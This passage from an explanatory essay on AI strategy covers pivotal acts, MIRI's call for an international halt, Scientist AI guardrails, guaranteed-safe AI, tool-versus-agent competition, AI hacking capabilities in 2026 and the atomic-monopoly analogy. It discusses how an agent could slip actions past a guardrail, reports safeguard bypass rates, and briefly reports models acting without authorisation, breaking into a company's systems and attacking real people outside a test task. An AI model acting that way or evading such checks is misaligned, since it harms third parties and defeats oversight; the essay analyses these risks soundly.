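| Developer races | 0.4 | −0.125 |

Racing is better for the developer whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The result changes if the winner gains no control over the loser and each developer values a win by either side at 0.25. A developer that starts a race by itself then expects −0.125 instead of 0, so neither has a reason to start. In this example, the prospect of control causes the race.

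A defender of pivotal acts could argue that a strictly limited act, which leaves rivals free to do everything except build dangerous AI, is closer to the second case. But the rivals would have to believe that the winner would stop there, and Christiano's point about power gives them a reason to doubt it. The plan's supporters recognized the temptation to go further, and *Task-directed AGI* calls moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of an AI that keeps taking orders from its users.

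Soares responded in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He agreed that the situation creates an enormous moral hazard but didn't conclude that nobody should do anything, because he expected the world to end in that case. He also didn't conclude that he should shape the future to suit himself. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that pivotal acts are power grabs, if inaction is as dangerous as he believed. It is less effective against Critch's other point. A race shortens everyone's lead, so a company that announces the plan may lose the time it needs to carry it out safely. It could keep the plan secret, but the distrust would be worse if anyone found out.

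### MIRI's turn to an international halt

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI spent part of its time looking for more promising plans while supporting its older research programmes on a smaller scale. One of its staff said in 2022 that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their alignment research had failed. Some of it had produced results, but too slowly to matter before AGI arrived.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 to put policy first. After the release of ChatGPT, many more people, including policymakers, were discussing the risk of extinction from AI. MIRI came to think it more likely that governments would restrict the development of unaligned superhuman AI, and that humanity might take on a large project to end the acute risk period.

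In May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team set out a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which presents the team's views and not those of MIRI as a whole. The team wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it when they decide to. It expects this to lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to continue, which could take decades. The team rates a halt as low risk for loss of control of AI, misuse and war, and medium risk for locking in a bad regime.

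The agenda compares the halt with three other scenarios: light regulation, a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and a US national project. The national project is the closest to the old plan. The American government would race to build advanced AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and take control of AI development worldwide. The team rates the risks of war, lock-in and loss of control as high and considers the project unacceptably dangerous. MIRI judged the strategy of leading and then restraining everyone else less harshly in 2017, although it had in mind a careful, alignment-focused project then, not a national race.

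Members of the team have since drafted an international agreement, including a version that would phase in the full set of restrictions. They acknowledge that it would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. It could also make authoritarian rule more likely in some ways, though they think the present course is worse in this respect.

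MIRI has kept most of its 2017 reasoning. It still wants to end the acute risk period first and settle the larger questions later, but it now hopes that governments can end that period without a powerful AI. This implies that MIRI has very little confidence that anyone will build the minimal aligned AGI in time, but not that it has much confidence in a treaty. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outside commentator read the new position as the "least-doomed strategy" of people who put the chance of doom at about 99% and know that a shutdown probably won't work. The commentator noted that other experienced researchers, including Christiano, gave much lower estimates of doom.

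The change is also in tension with Yudkowsky's earlier argument that humanity can't coordinate well enough to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely. A halt is easier in one respect, because it can end once researchers know how to build aligned AI. But until then, it may have to stop anyone with enough chips for decades. If it held, competitiveness would matter far less, because nobody would be allowed to build the unsafe alternative. Researchers could eventually build an aligned AI even if it was ten times as expensive and took years longer to develop.

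## Designs that are safer because they do less: Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI

MIRI's limited AI would still have carried out a task in the world. Other researchers propose designs that do even less. Scientist AI would only make predictions, and Safeguarded AI would control nothing until a separate program had checked a proof that it was safe. Neither could do everything an unrestricted AI can, so neither would match every rival. Their designers hope they will be good enough at scientific research, running critical infrastructure, or spotting when another AI is about to do harm.

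### An AI that predicts but has no goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build "Scientist AI" (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had described the design a few months earlier in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think an AI is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. A Scientist AI would be very intelligent but have few ways to act and no goals.

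The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then uses all the theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. Suppose a theory with 70% of the weight gives a new drug a 90% chance of working, and a rival theory with the other 30% gives it a 20% chance. The system's estimate is 69% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2).

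A language model trained on human text learns what people would write, which includes their errors and may include their goals. A Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote X" as a fact to explain, and the truth of X as only one possible explanation. Its developers would train it on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. If they rewarded it for the long-run accuracy of its predictions, it might learn to make the world more predictable.

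Bengio and his co-authors propose three uses for Scientist AI. In science, it would work out which experiment should best distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry out the experiment. As a guardrail, it would check the actions that other AIs propose. It could also help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An untrusted agent would be poorly suited to that research because it might suggest code with a hidden back door.

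### What the safety case establishes

A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if it would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail, by repeatedly underestimating the danger of what it allows.

They group all possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. Training can multiply that share by at most *C*, so the probability that it produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

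This step is simple algebra, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training doesn't reward a predictor for its effects on the world. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

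They note that the theorem does not assume independence, but the number in the example is so tiny because the errors are independent. Suppose a single bias, such as trusting any message with a soothing tone, causes all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors have this bias, 1% of them will make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that their estimate can fail if the training loss barely penalises the harmful errors. They also say that nobody can compute *C* or *R* in practice, and that tests could show that *R* is too large but could not certify that it is small.

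LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This claim covers only the predictor, which has less room to deceive anyone the closer its answers are to the ideal ones. It doesn't mean that a system without goals is as useful as one with them. The safety case also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, and any agents that people build on top of the predictor.

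Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The 2026 paper gives requirements but no algorithm for the step that sorts raw text into facts and claims, and it leaves experimental tests to future work. LawZero's more modest short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. This could be ready sooner but would offer weaker assurances, because such a model has already learned to imitate people.

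### The price of a guardrail

The simplest version of the guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. In an invented example, an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm at 0.01% for 8,000 of them, 0.1% for 1,500, 1% for 400 and 10% for 100. Its estimates are accurate, so about 16 of the actions are harmful.

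| The guardrail blocks actions rated above | Harmful actions that get through | Harmless actions blocked | Harmless actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no guardrail) | 16.3 | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 6.3 | 90 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 486 | 95% |
| 0.05% | 0.8 | 1,985 | 80% |

Each reduction in the threshold prevents less harm than the last and blocks more harmless actions for every harmful one it stops. Among actions rated 10% likely to be harmful, the guardrail blocks nine harmless ones for every harmful one. At 1% it blocks 99, and at 0.1% it blocks 999. In general, stopping one harmful action among those rated at probability *p* means blocking (1 − *p*)/*p* harmless ones.

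If the blocked actions are lost and all actions are equally valuable, the strictest threshold in the table leaves the agent about 80% as productive as an unguarded rival. This gap is bigger than the 10% Christiano thought society could probably handle, but far smaller than the tenfold gap that worried him. The remaining risk is an average of 0.8 harmful actions, or a 55% chance of at least one. That might be tolerable if the harm is a botched refund, but if it is a catastrophe, the only safe threshold in this example is one that blocks everything.

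A guardrail that predicts better would ease this trade-off because it could block harmful actions while blocking fewer harmless ones. But the example assumes accurate estimates, and an agent trying to get past the guardrail will look for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. If it can make a 10% risk look like 0.1%, the action passes the 0.5% threshold. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable" as the AI it guards. A Scientist AI can therefore be worse than its rivals at acting, but it must still be at least as good at predicting what actions will lead to.

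It also protects people only from agents whose developers install it. Bengio and colleagues think law and treaties would have to deal with the others. They add that regulation cannot remove the risk entirely, so humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend against a rogue one. If so, a competitive agent would still be necessary, and the Scientist AI would be a step towards building it.

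### Guaranteed safe AI

Whereas a guardrail estimates the risk of one action at a time, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes seeking a quantitative safety guarantee for the whole system. The approach has three parts: a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

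For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how power stations, cables and demand respond to the AI's commands. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year. Operators would use the AI only if the verifier accepted a proof that it stays within this limit. The model needs to describe only what bears on the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the danger rather than underestimate it.

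This arrangement helps with competitiveness. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so developers could have the most capable AI available design the controller and search for the proof, even if they didn't trust it. They would rely only on a small program that checks the proof. Unlike Yudkowsky's Provability Oracle, the scheme also gives people a working controller they can use, along with the proof.

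The main weakness is that the proof applies only to a model of the grid. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, and that the chance of a blackout would then be 10% a year. This alone adds a risk of one in 500 a year, which is 2,000 times the proven limit. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee a model's safety either, because errors in observation, memory or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

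The scheme is therefore most promising for systems that engineers already know how to model, such as software, microchips and power grids. It is much less promising for running a company or negotiating a treaty, since nobody can write down an adequate model of those. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse. It cites evidence that agents can learn such models with error that can be measured, but it presents the combined system as a goal for future research.

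### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built its Safeguarded AI programme on this scheme, with Dalrymple as its first director. An early version of ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59 million. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, published a revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, which describes the programme's two original aims. The first was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use this to help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

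That was an attempt at both conversion and coordination. But Ammann now thinks a timely international consensus is less likely, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient.

ARIA also cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research. In a question-and-answer piece from ARIA (2025), the director at the time said he probably would not have selected any team for it, because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. The £18 million set aside for it went to tools for modelling and proof. The decision makes sense if the scheme can use whatever AI is best at finding proofs, because ARIA then doesn't need to compete with the leading developers to build one.

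The tools are meant for domains such as secure software and hardware, energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann says the work is urgent because AI agents can now write software far faster than anyone can verify it. According to a later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has moved on to practical trials, but they test proofs about software and hardware, not a gatekeeper for a powerful general AI.

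### Why agents might win anyway

The best-known objection to designs like these comes from the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information and lets them decide what to do with it, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both economically and intellectually.

The economic argument is that people are slow. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. This handicap grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 55 minutes to do a job and a person takes five minutes to check the result. A rival firm that skips the check is only slightly faster. If both firms then get an AI that works 100 times as fast, the rival finishes in 33 seconds, while the firm that checks takes about ten times as long. By Christiano's standard, the relative delay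 from the same five-minute check has gone from tolerable to far too large.

Gwern adds that people usually want a result, not advice about how to get it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that even somebody who asks only for a plan may end up with an agent, because the most effective plan may be to put the AI itself in charge.

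Gwern's other argument is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to try next and how long to think. Suppose a bug first appeared in one of 1,024 successive versions of a program. A programmer can find that version in 10 tests by choosing each one after seeing the previous result, but would need 1,023 to be sure of finding it if every test had to be chosen in advance. Gwern also reasons that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as any tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

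This last point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is. If the best tool were 90% as good as the best agent, Gwern would be right, but the tool might still be competitive enough. Many of the choices he describes also don't require an AI with goals in the outside world. A Scientist AI could pick the same 10 tests because those should reduce its uncertainty most.

### Putting the agency somewhere else

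In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the worry that agents will outcompete non-agentic systems. They answer that the component that acts can be separate from the predictor, which has to stay honest. Ordinary program code, which people can read and audit, would run searches, query databases and call other software, consulting the predictor at each step. The predictor would still have no preference about the outcome. Because no person has to approve every step, this design removes much of the delay described in Gwern's economic argument.

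It is a weaker answer to his argument about intelligence. The predictor can learn from records of past actions, but the design rules out training it on whether its own answers led to good results. Other developers use that kind of training to teach agents to complete long projects. Bengio and colleagues exclude it because they think it is also how AIs acquire hidden goals. They don't estimate how much ability the predictor loses as a result, though knowing that would settle whether Scientist AI can compete.

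Their guarantee also covers only the predictor. If the surrounding code pursues goals through a series of actions, the combined system is an agent, and the paper leaves the safety of such agents to later work. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions. This suggests that a predictor alone couldn't do everything LawZero wants, roughly as Gwern would have expected.

### Making the unsafe design illegal

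Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that AI is most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Systems that lack at least one of these properties can still be very useful. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that answers difficult scientific questions can be general and intelligent without acting on its own.

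Aguirre wants governments to stop developers from building AI that combines all three. He proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems, strict legal liability for building the dangerous combination, and lighter rules for tools. Tools would then compete only with other legal products. Gwern himself accepts that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

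Good tools could also make such a law easier to pass. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will coordinate more readily if they can get many of AI's benefits safely. If tools provided 90% of what agents could, a country that banned agents would give up 10% of the benefits instead of nearly all of them.

However, the line between tools and agents is hard to enforce. Bengio and colleagues explain how a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Anyone with a copy of the system could do this at home, so rules about what companies may sell would not prevent it. Limits on computing power are more robust because they restrict how capable the resulting agent could be. But they would also restrict the tools, including a guardrail that must be as capable as the most dangerous agent it might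 face.

Anyone who builds such an agent illegally won't put a guardrail on it. Defenders would then need something that works against an opponent who may be more capable than they are. ARIA's new focus helps here. If a proof correctly shows that no input can make a program reveal its secrets, even a more intelligent attacker can't find one. Within the area the proof covers, a weaker defender can therefore hold out against a stronger attacker, though the attacker could still bribe an employee, tamper with the hardware or exploit something that the proof's model of the system left out.

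## The lead in hacking ability held by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI had the most capable hacking AIs that anyone had publicly tested, and neither company gave the public full use of them. Their lead is therefore a partial test of how long an advantage in one key domain lasts and what its holder can do with it.

### Two restricted releases

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and building working attacks, called exploits, that use them. Anthropic decided against a general release because it expected attackers to misuse the model. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux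 Foundation, and Anthropic planned to share the model with more than 40 organisations (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026). Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026).

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but have it refuse advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers would get the full ability first, and more defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

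This lets OpenAI sell the model, but it depends on the restrictions holding. When OpenAI's testers tried to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors for misuse and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. But attackers can't make any attempts on a model that its developer withholds, unless they can steal it.

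Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

### The 32-step test

Much of the public evidence about the lead comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a model that gets stuck usually makes no further progress.

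Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The table also includes results for two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

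| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June) | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models by July | 6 or 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier one had failed, so some of the improvement was probably real.

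The test is also easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, the designers have planted a route to the end, nobody is defending, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How long the lead lasted

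Anthropic held the lead alone for a few weeks at most. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out in April, and in May it matched the score that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had achieved a month earlier.

The two companies together had a longer lead over open-weight models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that lead at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI measured it by matching open-weight models to older closed models with similar scores. On short tests of individual skills, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

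Both of those closed models came out before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump. The first signs were mixed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it was well behind the best models at building exploits. Those models achieved the most serious kind of exploit for about 20 of 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

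GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), considered it so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then released them publicly. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14% (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged on Anthropic's behalf that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests.

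By this measure, an ability that Anthropic had restricted in early April was available to anyone with suitable computers less than five months later. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting open-weight rivals as dangerous, but the US government similarly estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

The lead was wider in long attacks than in finding single flaws. In October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. In November, another security firm had several models search for flaws planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, found 93% of them per run, more than any of the five closed models tested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability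 Discovery New Test*. The test included no Anthropic model, but it suggests that little of the lead remained in finding fairly ordinary flaws.

A developer that is behind overall can also concentrate on the domain that matters. Z.ai's model reportedly beat leading American models on CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing real software flaws, but trailed them on other security and coding tests. A general lead therefore doesn't guarantee an equally large lead in every key domain.

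### A harder test in December

While open-weight models were catching up with Mythos Preview, the leaders' models had improved further. AISI spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

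Perfect scores make this result less sensitive to chance than the earlier ones, but the test still had limitations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, its software lacked recent updates, and AISI had turned off one important defence because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But it considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

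The NCSC used an estimate that open-weight models lag by four to six months, and expected them to reach Astra's level during 2027. The companies therefore kept their lead through the year, although they were no longer the only ones with the abilities Mythos Preview had in April. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of four to seven months means handling tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, a useful but far from overwhelming advantage. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, it was unclear whether the trend had sped up or this was a single jump.

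### What defenders did with the time

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic had the same idea in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that the Glasswing partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Some were decades old, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Breakthrough* mentions a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg.

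But this is a count of flaws found, and finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone has confirmed it, written a fix and tested it, and they have installed the new version. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but installing the fixes depends on thousands of separate organisations, some of which can't interrupt a service whenever an update arrives. Once a fix is published, attackers also know that the old version has a flaw.

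Suppose one company's systems contain 20 of the flaws. If developers repair 90% of flaws in time and the company installs 90% of the repairs, each flaw has an 81% chance of being fixed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 20 are fixed is only 1.5%. If both rates rise to 99%, that chance is 67%. Not every flaw is enough to let an attacker in, so the company may be safer than these figures suggest. But the improvement depends on both rates, and whoever has the best AI has little control over how many repairs the company installs.

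Little public evidence shows how quickly these organisations installed the repairs, but the official advice suggests that many were too slow. In December, the NCSC told organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take systems offline if they can't scan, repair or monitor them, since finding more flaws doesn't protect a machine that nobody can update. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency acknowledged that none of its advice was new, so the remaining problem was mostly getting people to follow it.

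The Glasswing partners also did not find every flaw. Four months after the project began, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had discovered 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). This is the company's own count, and some of the flaws may already have been awaiting repair. In September, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had found two previously unknown flaws during a test based on V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. Google had been a Glasswing partner since April. Either earlier searches missed these flaws or newer code introduced them, in which case the searches have to continue for as long as the code keeps changing.

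The head start did not prevent serious attacks either. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Nobody knows how many other attacks the repairs prevented, so these don't show that Glasswing failed. Repairs to widely used software protect anyone who installs them, including people who never had access to Mythos Preview. They don't protect software that an organisation wrote for itself and nobody examined.

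After about five months, defenders had removed many flaws but had not made computer networks secure in general. Open-weight models then gave attackers much of the ability that Anthropic had withheld, and let defenders outside the chosen group search their own software cheaply. In the November comparison, DeepSeek's model cost less than a dollar per confirmed flaw, though this figure excluded part of the cost of a full search.

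### Whether anyone could have stopped rival AI projects

Glasswing was an attempt to withstand attackers, but a company with a lead in hacking might also use it to keep others from building dangerous AI, as in MIRI's idea of a pivotal act. The company would have to break into all serious competitors' systems, do enough damage to stop their work, and keep them from recovering.

Mythos Preview probably couldn't have done this in April, when AISI had evidence only of its ability against weakly defended networks. Astra was a more plausible candidate by the autumn, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test on real software and hardware it solved only 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. A major AI developer or government laboratory is likely to be among the harder targets, with staff who would notice an attack and disconnect their systems.

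Even a successful break-in might only delay a competitor. The competitor's researchers would still know how to build the model, and they could restore their work from backups and replace damaged machines. Open-weight models are even harder to stop, because an attack on the developer can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. To halt progress for long, the attacker would have to repeat the sabotage while its victims improved their defences and their governments looked for ways to retaliate, and a lead of four to seven months doesn't leave much time for that.

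There is no public evidence that either company tried, though a secret operation, particularly by a government, might not have come to light. In public, the companies did almost the opposite. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop AI themselves, so that they could make their products harder to attack.

Booz Allen Hamilton argued for a lasting national advantage in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), urging the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch". The firm is a large government contractor, so it stands to gain from this policy. Its specific recommendations were mainly about faster defence, binding deadlines for critical infrastructure, and continuous measurement of what other countries' AI can do. It also warned that the rest of the world was catching up quickly.

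If one developer had been five years ahead instead of five months, it might have repaired most important software before anyone else could attack it, or disabled rivals who had no adequate defence. The events of 2026 suggest that a lead of a few months in hacking is not enough to settle a contest, at least when the holder uses it mainly to find flaws for other people to repair. They don't refute the broader idea that superiority in a key domain can be decisive.

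It is also unclear how far the case applies to a safe AI. Mythos Preview and Astra were leading commercial models. Nobody had proved either design safe, and models from both companies acted without authorisation in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Anthropic model tried to attack real people outside the task AISI had given it. The two companies got their lead by building some of the most capable general-purpose AI, not by making a limited design excel at one thing. If a safer design with the same hacking ability had taken five months longer to build, open-weight models would have been about as good at hacking by the time it was ready.

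## The American atomic monopoly and proposals for an AI monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. This monopoly lasted roughly ten times as long as the lead in hacking that American AI companies held in 2026, and the weapon was far more destructive. But the United States didn't use its monopoly to take control of the world, or even to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Anyone who thinks a lead in AI would be decisive therefore needs a reason to expect AI to be different.

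### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The monopoly was less formidable than it looked from outside. Declassified American figures show how few bombs there were.

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The United States stored its early bombs in parts, and a team of about 40 people needed around two days to assemble one. Until 1948 it had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, all modified B-29s from one base in New Mexico. To reach Soviet cities, the bombers would have had to fly from bases abroad and get past the air defences.

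Nobody was sure what the bombs would achieve, either. In May 1949, a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender as a result. Soviet troops could still have advanced quickly into Western Europe.

Joshua Fox suggested in Katja Grace's reading group that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another commenter doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might only have encouraged Stalin to take the rest of Europe. The stockpile figures support the second view. Bombs also can't occupy or inspect a country,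 and the United States was sending home the army that could have tried. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, because voters wanted the soldiers back and the government wanted to save money.

The American government tried to turn its atomic monopoly into permanent international control. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous atomic facilities and inspected every country. No state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and set up controls afterwards. It also objected to losing its veto in an organisation where its opponents had most of the votes. Accepting the plan would also have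 meant stopping its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons.

Some people wanted to use force instead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions that the usually pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell mostly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The US government rejected preventive war, partly because it considered a surprise attack morally repugnant and partly because it doubted one would work.

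Groves's proposal resembles a pivotal act, since it required the United States only to keep others from getting the bomb. But to attack the Soviet facilities in time, the United States would have had to know where they were and how soon they would produce a weapon. In 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

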